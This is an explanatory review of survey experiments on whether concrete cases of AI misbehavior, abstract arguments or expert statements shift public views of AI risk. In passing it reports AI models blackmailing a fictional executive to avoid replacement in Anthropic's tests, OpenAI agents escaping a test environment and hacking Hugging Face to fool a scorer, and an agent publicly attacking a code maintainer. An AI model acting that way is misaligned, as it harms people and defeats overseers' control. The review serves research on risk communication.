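# Do concrete examples of AI misbehavior change how the public sees AI risk? The experimental evidence

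## What is being compared, and how a survey experiment measures it

Researchers in AI risk communication study how the things people read, hear and watch about artificial intelligence (AI) affect how dangerous they think it is and what laws they want. They borrow their methods from political science and election campaigns. One question is whether an account of a specific case of AI misbehavior shifts opinion, and whether it does so more than a general argument or a warning from experts. People who wanted to warn the public in 2023 had few dramatic cases to cite, but by the end of 2026 AI systems under test had broken into the computers of several outside organizations. Researchers try to measure how each kind of material affects opinion with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to see different material and then compare their answers.

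### Three kinds of message

A *concrete example* is an account of one specific event or test in which AI did something harmful or unwanted, or in which a person used AI to do it. In one from August 2026, a man told his AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes weeks further ahead than the rules allowed and knocked another customer off the waiting list. Tuquero (2026) told that story alongside much more serious ones in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

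An *abstract argument* is reasoning about why AI could be dangerous that does not rest on any particular event. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 collection by the research group AI Impacts, includes the "second species" argument, which is roughly that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, AI will in effect be a species that does both better than humans, and so AI will dominate humans. People can follow or reject this argument without knowing anything about existing AI systems. For example, one reply in the collection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously come to dominate them.

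An *expert statement* is persuasive because of who signed or said it. The classic example is a single sentence that AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023, quoted in full in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no reasons, so readers who accept it are trusting the signers. A newer statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on July 28, 2026. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures.

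Real campaign material mixes all of this, as when experts describe incidents or news stories about incidents quote experts. To compare an example with an argument, an experimenter has to keep the two texts alike in length, tone and the severity of the harm. Even then, the experiment compares only one example with one argument. If a dull example has less effect than a well-written argument, that is weak evidence about examples in general.

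### Misuse, demonstrations and real incidents

Examples also differ in who or what went wrong. In human misuse, the AI does something bad because its user wants it to. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) gave some of their American respondents a text about this kind of misuse, in which candidates use AI to make videos of their opponents doing and saying things that never happened. The text is a borderline case of a concrete example because it mentions no particular candidate or date.

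In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build a situation to find out whether an AI system will misbehave in it. The standard example is the 2025 "blackmail" tests, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Agentic misalignment*. The researchers put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had written the scenario so that honest options, such as appealing to the rest of the board, seemed unavailable. They stressed that no real people were involved and that they knew of no such behavior in real use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail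 tests, but they found new kinds of misbehavior in newer models, again in simulations.

Real incidents are cases in which an AI system fails or acts against instructions in real use. The gym booking is a trivial example. Lynch and colleagues describe a nastier one, in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

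The most prominent incident of 2026 reached the public in stages. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its own models had done it during a cybersecurity test. With their usual safeguards reduced, they had left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. Early accounts described an agent looking for the answers to the test. The known damage was modest, limited to some credentials and a small amount of internal data. On August 26 OpenAI published a full report, and two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published another. These investigators found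 about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, rather than the one or two previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also corrected the account of the motive. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot".

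People's understanding of the Hugging Face incident therefore depends on when they heard about it and from whom. A week after the August reports, Tuquero's explainer for general readers still gave the motive reported in July, that the agents expected to find the solution at Hugging Face. Two experimenters could describe this same incident to their respondents in noticeably different ways.

There is good reason to doubt that a result for one kind of example will hold for another, because people can dismiss each kind differently. Someone who reads about a faked campaign video can blame the candidate rather than the technology. Someone who reads about the blackmail tests can object that the researchers contrived the situation. A break-in at a real company is harder to dismiss, but people still argue about whose fault it was. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face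 hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue, saying it had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI had intended. Some people also suspect a stunt even when the harm is real. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second.

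### What a message can change

"Concern about AI" covers several things that researchers measure with different questions. Two of them make up *risk perception*: how worrying a person finds a harm, and how likely they think it is. To measure worry, Jungherr and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the use of AI in campaigns worried them a lot. Likelihood is harder to measure, partly because the answer format can change people's estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal 2024 poll that asked Americans how probable it was that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%, because a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. People who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower answers than people who typed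 a number or moved a slider, so small shifts in such estimates deserve some suspicion.

Support for a policy is a separate outcome, and it depends a lot on how drastic the policy is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning certain kinds of advanced AI. Respondents to Jungherr and colleagues' survey gave strict government supervision of powerful AI an average of 4.1 on a 7-point scale, and an immediate stop 3.2.

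*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important. A voter can favor a ban on some kind of AI and still choose candidates entirely on the cost of living. Willingness to act, for instance by calling a representative or giving money, is a further step beyond salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and this is its main criticism of them.

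A message can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. When Jungherr and colleagues told people about faked campaign videos, support for an immediate halt to AI development rose, but people thought no worse of the parties and had no less faith in the fairness of elections. Concern about one danger also need not displace concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that people who had read catastrophic warnings remained concerned about present-day problems. People's ratings of how convincing a message is appear to be a poor measure of whether it changes their minds. The AI Impacts poll included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising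 their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

### Random assignment and control groups

People who followed the Hugging Face story closely were probably already more interested in AI, so finding that they worry more than others would be weak evidence that the story caused their worry. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared one week after OpenAI's admission, and anyone who answered a poll in August could have seen both, which makes their effects hard to separate. Random assignment avoids these problems. A computer decides by chance who sees which text, so apart from the text, the groups differ only by luck. The *treatment* group sees the material being tested, and the *control* group sees nothing or something unrelated.

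Jungherr and colleagues ran their experiment this way in June 2024 with 1,985 Americans. One group of 497 read about faked videos. Two more groups read about routine uses of AI in campaigns, such as drafting emails or tailoring messages to voters, and a control group of 497 read nothing. The groups still differed somewhat by chance, with men making up 56% of the faked-video group and 49% of the control group. When asked afterwards what the text had described, about three quarters of the faked-video group picked the right answer. The measured effect is an average over everyone in the group, including those who skimmed, so it probably understates the text's effect on attentive readers.

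With a control group that reads nothing, an experimenter cannot separate the effect of a disturbing story from the effect of being made to think about AI at all. The groups that read about email drafting help separate the two, and people who read about faked videos were more worried than those groups as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gave its baseline group a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. But the article was about a technique for blocking malicious use of AI, which may itself have reassured or alarmed readers. In late 2026, even a control group that reads nothing includes people who have heard about the Hugging Face incident. For people who already know about it, a treatment text is only a reminder, so the experiment will find a small effect even if the news itself had a large one.

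Good experiments are also *preregistered*, meaning that the researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Jungherr and colleagues preregistered their study, which measured twelve outcomes. If a text had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would still come out "significant" at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Preregistration does not lower that figure, but it stops researchers from picking out a significant outcome afterwards and presenting it as the one they had planned to focus on.

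### Effect sizes and sample sizes

The simplest measure of an effect is the share of the treatment group who agree minus the share of the control group who do. In the faked-video experiment, 38% of the treatment group wanted AI development halted, against 29% of the control group, a *percentage-point effect* of 9. For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. On the worry question the SD was 1.89, so a text that raised average worry by 0.38 points would have an *SD effect* of 0.2. On a yes-or-no question with opinion near 50%, an SD effect of 0.2 is about 10 percentage points.

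Both measures are subject to *ceiling effects*, which limit how far opinion can move when most people already hold the view. In an earlier survey by Jungherr and colleagues, 76% of respondents were already worried about campaigns using AI to fake social media posts from supporters, so a message could raise that share by at most 24 points. Support for a halt started at 29% and had far more room to grow. If a message raises policy support much more than worry, the reason may be that most of its audience was already worried.

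How many people does an experiment need? Take two groups of 500, with opinion near 50% in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points either way. By the same method, the 9-point effect on support for a halt could really be anything from about 3 to 15 points. It is very unlikely to be zero, and its size is quite uncertain.

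Comparing two messages with each other is much harder, since both may work and the gap between them will usually be smaller than the gap between either one and silence. Say that an example really does beat an argument by 3 points. *Power* is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference which truly exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is then

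2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold for false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 500 per group, the chance of detecting that 3-point difference is only about one in six.

So a study can be large enough to show that a message works but far too small to show that it works better than another one. In a hypothetical study with three groups of 500, 46% of the control group support a law, compared with 52% of those who read an argument and 55% of those who read an example. The example's 9-point effect exceeds the 6-point margin of error, and the argument's 6-point effect falls just short of it. But the two messages differ by only 3 points, also with a 6-point margin, so the results don't show that only examples work, and the argument may well be the better of the two.

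Rankings of many messages are even less reliable. The main AI Impacts poll divided 500 people among eleven arguments, or about 45 per argument if the split was even. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is around 21 points. Lynch and colleagues give the same caution about their laboratory demonstrations, in which 20 runs per AI model were enough to show that a behavior recurs but not to rank the models.

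Experimenters who cannot recruit thousands of respondents can partly make up for this by asking the question both before and after the message, which removes much of the variation between people. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the 4,400 respondents needed per group falls to about 1,600. But people may remember their first answer and stick to it. In the main AI Impacts poll, 65% gave the same probability of catastrophe after reading an argument as before, and there is no way to tell from the poll which of them were unmoved and which wanted to look consistent.

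## Why an example might persuade more than an argument

Researchers have several theories about why a specific case might change minds more than general reasoning does. Most of the evidence comes from charity appeals, health campaigns and environmental messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* applies four of these theories to AI: people judge risks by the examples they remember, respond to what affects them personally, avoid thoughts of death, and underestimate exponential growth. The paper cites earlier psychology for each theory but does not measure any of them for AI, so all four are untested in this setting.

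### How an example could work

The *availability heuristic*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about an AI agent breaking into a company should think such break-ins more likely. The effect should be largest among people who knew of no earlier cases, and it may not make human extinction seem more likely, because a break-in hardly resembles it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* illustrates the heuristic with Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a lawsuit. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until the press reported stories like his in August 2025. The searches are evidence of interest, but they don't measure how likely people think such harms are.

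Exemplification theory, developed by the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann, also concerns memory. According to *Exemplification Theory in Health and Risk Messaging*, people store and retrieve simple, concrete, emotionally arousing depictions of events more readily than abstract ones. If so, one vivid incident should outweigh a statistic about how rare such incidents are, and people should still remember it after forgetting an argument. Bigsby and Bigman combined 26 results from 5,480 people and found that messages containing such depictions persuaded more than messages without them, with a pooled effect of 0.26. The comparison messages included statistics, so this is not a clean test of examples against arguments.

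The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous people described by numbers. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people about this effect in field experiments on charitable giving. Those people then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the others. If the effect carries over to AI, an example needs a victim people can picture, such as Adam Raine or the matplotlib maintainer whom an AI agent publicly attacked. The Hugging Face incident is a poor fit because its victim was a company.

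The *self-reference effect* is that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* extends this effect from remembering to caring and acting. If this holds, stories about children or jobs should persuade well, while a story about a break-in at a software company, however concrete, may have little advantage over an argument.

Finally, a good story can absorb readers so much that they stop arguing with it, which researchers call *transportation*. This should make a long, well-told account more persuasive than a two-sentence summary of the same event, and it should help most with people inclined to resist the message. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments and found that stories provoked less resistance than other messages, by 0.21 standard deviations. But readers who aren't scrutinizing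 a message may also fail to notice how strong its facts are, which could also hurt a campaign with good evidence. *Strategic Storytelling* reports, from three experiments, that putting facts in a story can make them either more or less persuasive.

### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Examples could also persuade more because arguments that warn of extinction persuade poorly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* invokes terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and reject the message. If so, a warning of extinction should leave concern unchanged or even lower it, and the same warning should work better if it doesn't mention death.

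The suicide stories that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* presents as a success are also about death, and so is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that the paper credits with affecting opinion and policy. The paper attributes the film's success to its audience's experience, since many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, people respond to dangers they can connect to something they know, and the avoidance of death explains little.

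Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months, reaching four times its starting level after one year. Someone who expects the same gain every year will predict 16 times the starting level after five years, but the right answer is 1,024. Warnings that depend on AI rapidly improving itself may therefore sound like fantasy. The bias shouldn't weaken the "second species" argument, which doesn't depend on the speed of progress. Experimenters could test whether the bias matters by comparing the persuasiveness of arguments that rely on rapid growth with that of arguments that don't.

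The remaining explanation is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people can't relate one to their own experience. This is the self-reference effect again, and it doesn't necessarily favor examples, because an abstract argument can also be personal if it is about the reader's own job.

The number of victims might matter too. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering 13,259 people, links larger groups of victims to less help. Extinction would have the largest possible group of victims, but findings about donations may not apply to opinions about AI.

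### Personal relevance, tested on other risks

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of personal relevance. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives under a policy failure, with an AI system suggesting details that fitted their circumstances. Others read a ready-made story on the issue or wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The policy failure was a medical appointment delayed by cuts to science funding in one preregistered experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people).

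Making a risk feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it. Personalized stories made the risk feel closer than ready-made ones did, by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. Support for the relevant policies, however, rose by 0.16 SD for science funding and 0.54 SD for satellites. When personalized stories were compared with unrelated writing instead, the science-funding effect shrank to 0.10 SD, which could be chance.

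Support for science funding rose among people who had known little about the subject and barely changed among those who knew more. If AI is similar, examples will persuade less now that the subject is widely covered in the news. However, the ready-made science story was about a girl cured of cancer, so it differed from the personalized ones in much more than personal relevance.

### Stories against facts and reasons

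Much more research compares stories with other kinds of message. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies, nearly all about health, in which some people got a story and others got something like a brochure. Stories were more persuasive overall by 0.14 SD immediately afterwards. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covers 25 studies and reports a similar effect, a correlation of 0.063 (about 0.13 SD). In that analysis, audio and video stories had significant effects but printed ones did not, which matters because many survey experiments use short printed texts.

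Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) studied radio, television and film in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories shifted attitudes by 0.28 SD and beliefs by 0.32 SD. Only 14 comparisons tested a story against a non-narrative message with the same content. In those, stories had an estimated advantage of 0.23 SD (95% interval −0.13 to 0.60), so they might be much more persuasive or slightly less. None of the 14 measured salience, meaning how high people ranked the issue among their priorities.

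Two other meta-analyses compare stories specifically with statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) covers health campaigns, and Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, cover the environment. The answer depends on the outcome:

| Meta-analysis | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oschatz and Marker | No difference (0.02 SD) | Stories ahead by 0.17 SD | Stories ahead by 0.16 SD |
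| Rahmani and colleagues | No clear difference (0.01 SD) | Unclear (0.44 SD, very imprecise) | No clear difference (0.11 SD) |
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Statistics ahead | Statistics ahead | Stories ahead |
| Choi and colleagues | Stories raise risk perception | Statistics help under some conditions | Stories raise intentions |

Stories do best at changing what people plan to do. The results for attitudes conflict. Stories generally have no advantage in changing beliefs, though Choi and colleagues' finding on risk perception is an exception. This fits poorly with the availability heuristic, which is a theory about beliefs. In another meta-analysis, which pooled 50 studies of stories against statistics with 13,113 participants, the overall difference was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of 0.016, or roughly 0.03 SD).

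An average effect near zero can hide effects that cancel out. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when the threat is severe, concerns health or affects the reader personally, and less otherwise. It is hard to tell which result applies to AI risk, because a takeover would be about as severe as a threat can be but isn't a health issue and doesn't feel personal to most people.

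Transportation, or immersion in a story, explains little of whatever advantage stories have. In Oschatz and Marker's data, it accounted for about 0.01 SD of the immediate effect, though few of their studies measured it. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that immersion added almost nothing once they took account of how close the risk felt.

All of this applies imperfectly to AI. Health campaigners can say how many people a disease kills each year, but there are no such figures for AI takeover. The alternative to an example is therefore an abstract argument, which may be less persuasive than a good statistic. An account of an AI incident may also be too brief to count as a story, with hardly any characters and no resolution.

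### The identifiable victim effect under scrutiny

The identifiable victim effect is weaker than its fame suggests. *The identifiable victim effect*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single child in poverty. A later reanalysis that adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, reduced the correlation to 0.002.

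Maier and colleagues (2024) then repeated part of Small and colleagues' work. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, with an interval up to 0.3%. A very small effect remains possible, since a correlation of 0.05 would explain 0.25%. In another replication, 1,835 Americans read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and said how much of a $5 payment they would donate. Neither the names and pictures nor the number of children made a detectable difference. The original experiment had 120 participants. Because naming a victim may have almost no effect even on donations, these results give little reason to expect it to transform opinion about AI.

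### How people can dismiss an example

People may also draw no general lesson from an example because they treat it as a one-off, but there is evidence that they don't readily do this with AI. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an office assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the second experiment, with 684 people, those who read that the assistant was an AI came to think worse of AIs in general, while those who read about a human assistant did not come to think worse of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI's mistake in a government welfare program counted against other AIs more than a human's mistake counted against other humans.

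These results make examples look powerful, but the office story was hard to dismiss because the assistant acted on purpose and nobody had set it up to misbehave. Readers can more easily dismiss the blackmail tests as contrived or the Hugging Face incident as a stunt. Manoli and colleagues also measured moral judgments rather than support for laws.

Another response is to blame the people in charge. Evidence on this is mixed. In a study by Stuart and Kneer that Manoli and colleagues summarize, 513 participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a decision that caused harm. In other experiments, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. An example that leads readers to blame the company could still be useful to someone who wants regulation, since laws on AI mostly bind companies. Readers might become much more supportive of controlling the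 firms that build AI even if they are no more afraid of AI itself.

### Predictions for AI

Experiments on AI can distinguish between some of these explanations. If examples persuade through availability, they will raise people's estimates of how likely such events are. If AI examples work like health stories, they will raise people's willingness to act more than they raise those estimates. And if personal relevance matters most, a story about a chatbot and a teenager will persuade people more than the Hugging Face incident will, and an argument about the reader's own job might too.

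The strong claim about death, that people simply shut out warnings that mention it, is the easiest to refute. It would be wrong if people who read a warning of extinction became more concerned than a control group. The warning could still be less effective than one that doesn't mention death, and only an experiment comparing the two directly could show whether it is.

If people discount AI misbehavior in contrived situations, laboratory demonstrations should have less effect than real incidents of similar severity. If people blame operators for real incidents, those incidents should increase support for regulating AI companies more than they increase fear of the technology.

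Any of these differences could be small. If examples beat arguments by 0.14 standard deviations, the overall advantage that Oschatz and Marker found for stories, an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

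## Randomized experiments that show people concrete examples

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to read about harm from AI, and those that did mostly used examples of human misuse or a mixture of dangers. Examples of misuse clearly raise worry about that misuse. They change opinions about AI as a whole much less, although support for halting AI development rose substantially in one experiment.

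### Faked campaign videos

Jungherr and colleagues ran that experiment in June 2024. In their text on faked campaign videos, they asked readers to picture such a video and told them that these videos are often captivating and sometimes reach people whom parties struggle to engage.

The table compares the 497 people who read this text with the 497 who read nothing. All questions used 7-point scales. The last column shows each effect divided by the spread of answers in the whole sample.

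| Outcome | Effect in points (95% interval) | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI in campaigns | 0.74 (0.52 to 0.95) | 0.39 |
| Belief that campaigns should not use AI | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.85) | 0.35 |
| Support for restricting AI in campaigns | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.82) | 0.33 |
| Feeling that AI reduces personal control | 0.28 (0.07 to 0.48) | 0.17 |
| Preference for safety over innovation in AI rules | 0.23 (0.02 to 0.43) | 0.14 |
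| Support for strict regulation of AI in general | 0.20 (−0.01 to 0.41) | 0.12 |
| Belief that elections are fair | −0.10 (−0.28 to 0.08) | −0.07 |
| Favorable view of political parties | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.11) | −0.04 |

The effect is smaller for questions further from the subject of the text. People generalized only partly from campaign videos to other AI. That they generalized at all fits Manoli and colleagues' finding that one AI's misconduct makes people think worse of others. If other examples work the same way, a story about AI agents breaking into a company will raise support for rules on hacking more than support for rules on AI in general.

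Support for a halt is a partial exception to this pattern. The researchers asked a yes-or-no question about whether the development, training and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. The faked-video text raised the share saying yes from 29% to 38%, with an interval on the difference of 3 to 15 points. By a rough calculation, this result barely remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the twelve outcomes they measured, while the results for personal control and for safety over innovation do not.

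The effect on support for a halt is about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for strict regulation in general. This is odd, because a halt is the more drastic policy and the regulation scale includes a 7-point version of the halt question. Chance could easily explain the difference. People may also have used the yes-or-no question about a halt to express disapproval, since nobody asked them what they would give up for one.

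People who read about routine uses of AI, such as drafting emails or tailoring messages to voters, were about 0.6 points less worried about AI in campaigns than people who read nothing. Perhaps the phrase "AI in campaigns" already makes people think of faked videos. If so, the control group had an example in mind before the experiment began, and the text would have had a larger effect on people who had never heard of such videos.

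Support for a halt was slightly higher among people who read the routine texts than in the control group, at about 31% for the text on tailored messages and about 32% for the text on emails. Support was only 6 points higher with the faked-video text than with the email text, with an interval from 0 to 12. Some of the 9-point effect may therefore come from reading anything about AI in politics.

People who read about faked videos saw more potential for AI to get voters involved than the control group did, by 0.29 points, although the researchers had expected them to see less. The text had called the videos captivating, and readers apparently believed it. People seem to absorb the incidental details of an example along with the warning, so an account of a hacking incident that dwells on how clever the agents were might leave readers impressed as well as worried.

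The purpose of an AI system also affects how people react to it. In April 2024 the same team asked 1,199 Americans about various uses of AI in campaigns. About 72% worried about AI-made images, videos or recordings designed to deceive voters, compared with 56% who worried about funny AI pictures of candidates, although the technology is much the same. Much of the effect of an example of misuse probably comes from the wrongdoing, and it is unclear how much of that effect an AI failure with no human wrongdoer would have.

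Opinions of political parties may have stayed the same because the text accused all parties alike, so readers had no particular party to punish. Jungherr and colleagues tested this a few days later in another preregistered experiment, with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. In each sample, some people read that Democratic candidates made such videos, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. The new text presented this as a recent report, so it sounded more like news, but it still didn't describe a specific video.

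Only one of the researchers' twelve comparisons of how people rated the two parties showed a detectable change. Republicans who read about Democratic fakes rated the Democratic Party slightly lower. For the other eleven, equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out changes of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Support for halting AI development rose clearly only among Democrats.

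On the whole, readers of these texts wanted tighter rules for AI but did not change their opinion of the parties. Jungherr and colleagues find this troubling, because parties can deceive voters with little harm to their own standing while pressure grows for bans that would also stop useful applications. The result is encouraging for campaigners who want strict rules. The researchers add that a short text may understate the effect of real events, which people encounter repeatedly, often on video, and discuss with friends.

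### News articles about the dangers of AI

Longer material may have larger effects. In an American experiment from May 2024, all participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. The 1,330 people in the control group read nothing else, while 877 people also read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, and 829 read a similar one on its benefits. The article on dangers covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, and warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. It listed possible harms without focusing on a particular event, so the experiment only loosely tests the effect of concrete examples.

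People who read the article on harms expected AI to have a worse impact on those areas of life, by 0.80 points on a 7-point scale. They also judged the balance of benefits and risks 0.67 points less favorably. But they rated federal regulation of AI only 0.21 points more important than the control group did. As with the faked videos, opinions about the harms in the text changed most and opinions about general policy changed least. The article on benefits had weaker effects: 0.40 points on expected impact and 0.24 on the balance of benefits and risks. It had no detectable effect on support for regulation.

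The researchers' exclusion rule could have distorted these numbers. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the rule removed no one from it. The remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may have different opinions about AI.

It is also unclear what made the article effective. In an earlier experiment that used single sentences and pictures, 55% of people who saw a warning that AI could end humanity supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message. The article was longer, looked like news and dealt with everyday matters such as schools and hospitals. Any of these differences might explain its greater effect.

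### Short definitions against longer descriptions

*Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, comes closer to testing the effect of added detail. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 people in the United States how much each of 16 dangers from AI concerned them, ranging from misinformation and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. A random 200 participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other 203 also saw a longer description, usually with examples.

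The group that saw the longer descriptions was 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. This estimate is too imprecise to support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. A quarter of participants had an average concern of 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. The margin of error would then be about 0.18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.3 points, a third of a standard deviation.

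The best estimate is about 0.15 SD, close to the advantage Oschatz and Marker found for stories over other messages. This study is good evidence against a large effect, but it had only about a quarter of the participants needed to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 SD, so it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the longer versions added length, explanation and examples all at once. Some described striking cases, such as scammers who cloned a child's voice to get money from a parent, and a person in China whom facial recognition picked out in a stadium crowd. The description of AI relationships quoted a user who mourned a chatbot after an update changed it.

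Other descriptions contained no real case. The one on superintelligence was an abstract argument with hypothetical scenarios, including a billion AI systems that are each smarter than any human, and an AI that takes over every resource on the planet to make as much money as possible. A few of the longer texts also included reassurances, for example that AI systems are not conscious as far as we know, or that humans are often biased too. Averaging across all 16 descriptions therefore mixes texts that should raise concern with texts that might lower it.

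An experiment could separate the effect of a real case from the effect of length by using short and long versions of each text, each with and without the case. If the two long versions raised concern equally, the case would not be adding to the long text's effect.

The different control groups may explain why this result looks so different from that of the news article experiment. Here, both groups read about 16 dangers, so even the short version reminded people how many things might go wrong. The study therefore measures the effect of adding detail to that reminder. In the news article experiment, the control group read about no dangers.

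Travis M. also suggests that participants may have already had settled views, since 74% said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI, or may have already been too concerned for their views to change much. The second explanation is not very convincing, because the typical participant was between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned and could still have become much more concerned.

People were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which are things people do with AI. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 dangers. An example of AI acting on its own could therefore raise concern more than another example of misuse, if people find it believable.

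### Using AI instead of reading about it

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a preregistered online experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, found that trying generative AI did not increase the risk people perceived and made them more positive about the technology. This may be because people who try a chatbot for a few minutes usually see it work. The alarming texts had the opposite effect, so they cannot have worked simply by making AI more familiar or more real.

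The contrast has limits because the automation research that Haslberger and colleagues build on is mostly about whether people fear for their own jobs and incomes. A pleasant session with a chatbot might not reassure someone about hacking or loss of control.

The participants also became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they felt no more at risk. Experimenters who measure only how at risk people feel could therefore miss a change in policy views, and those who find such a change should not assume that fear caused it.

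### AI acting against instructions

No known published experiment isolates the effect of a case in which an AI system acted against its instructions, whether in a laboratory demonstration such as the blackmail tests or in the incidents of 2026. The closest is a side test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which Hou, Hao and colleagues studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. To check that reading could change opinions in a single session at all, they also gave 100 people a packet of alarming articles and analyzed the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test.

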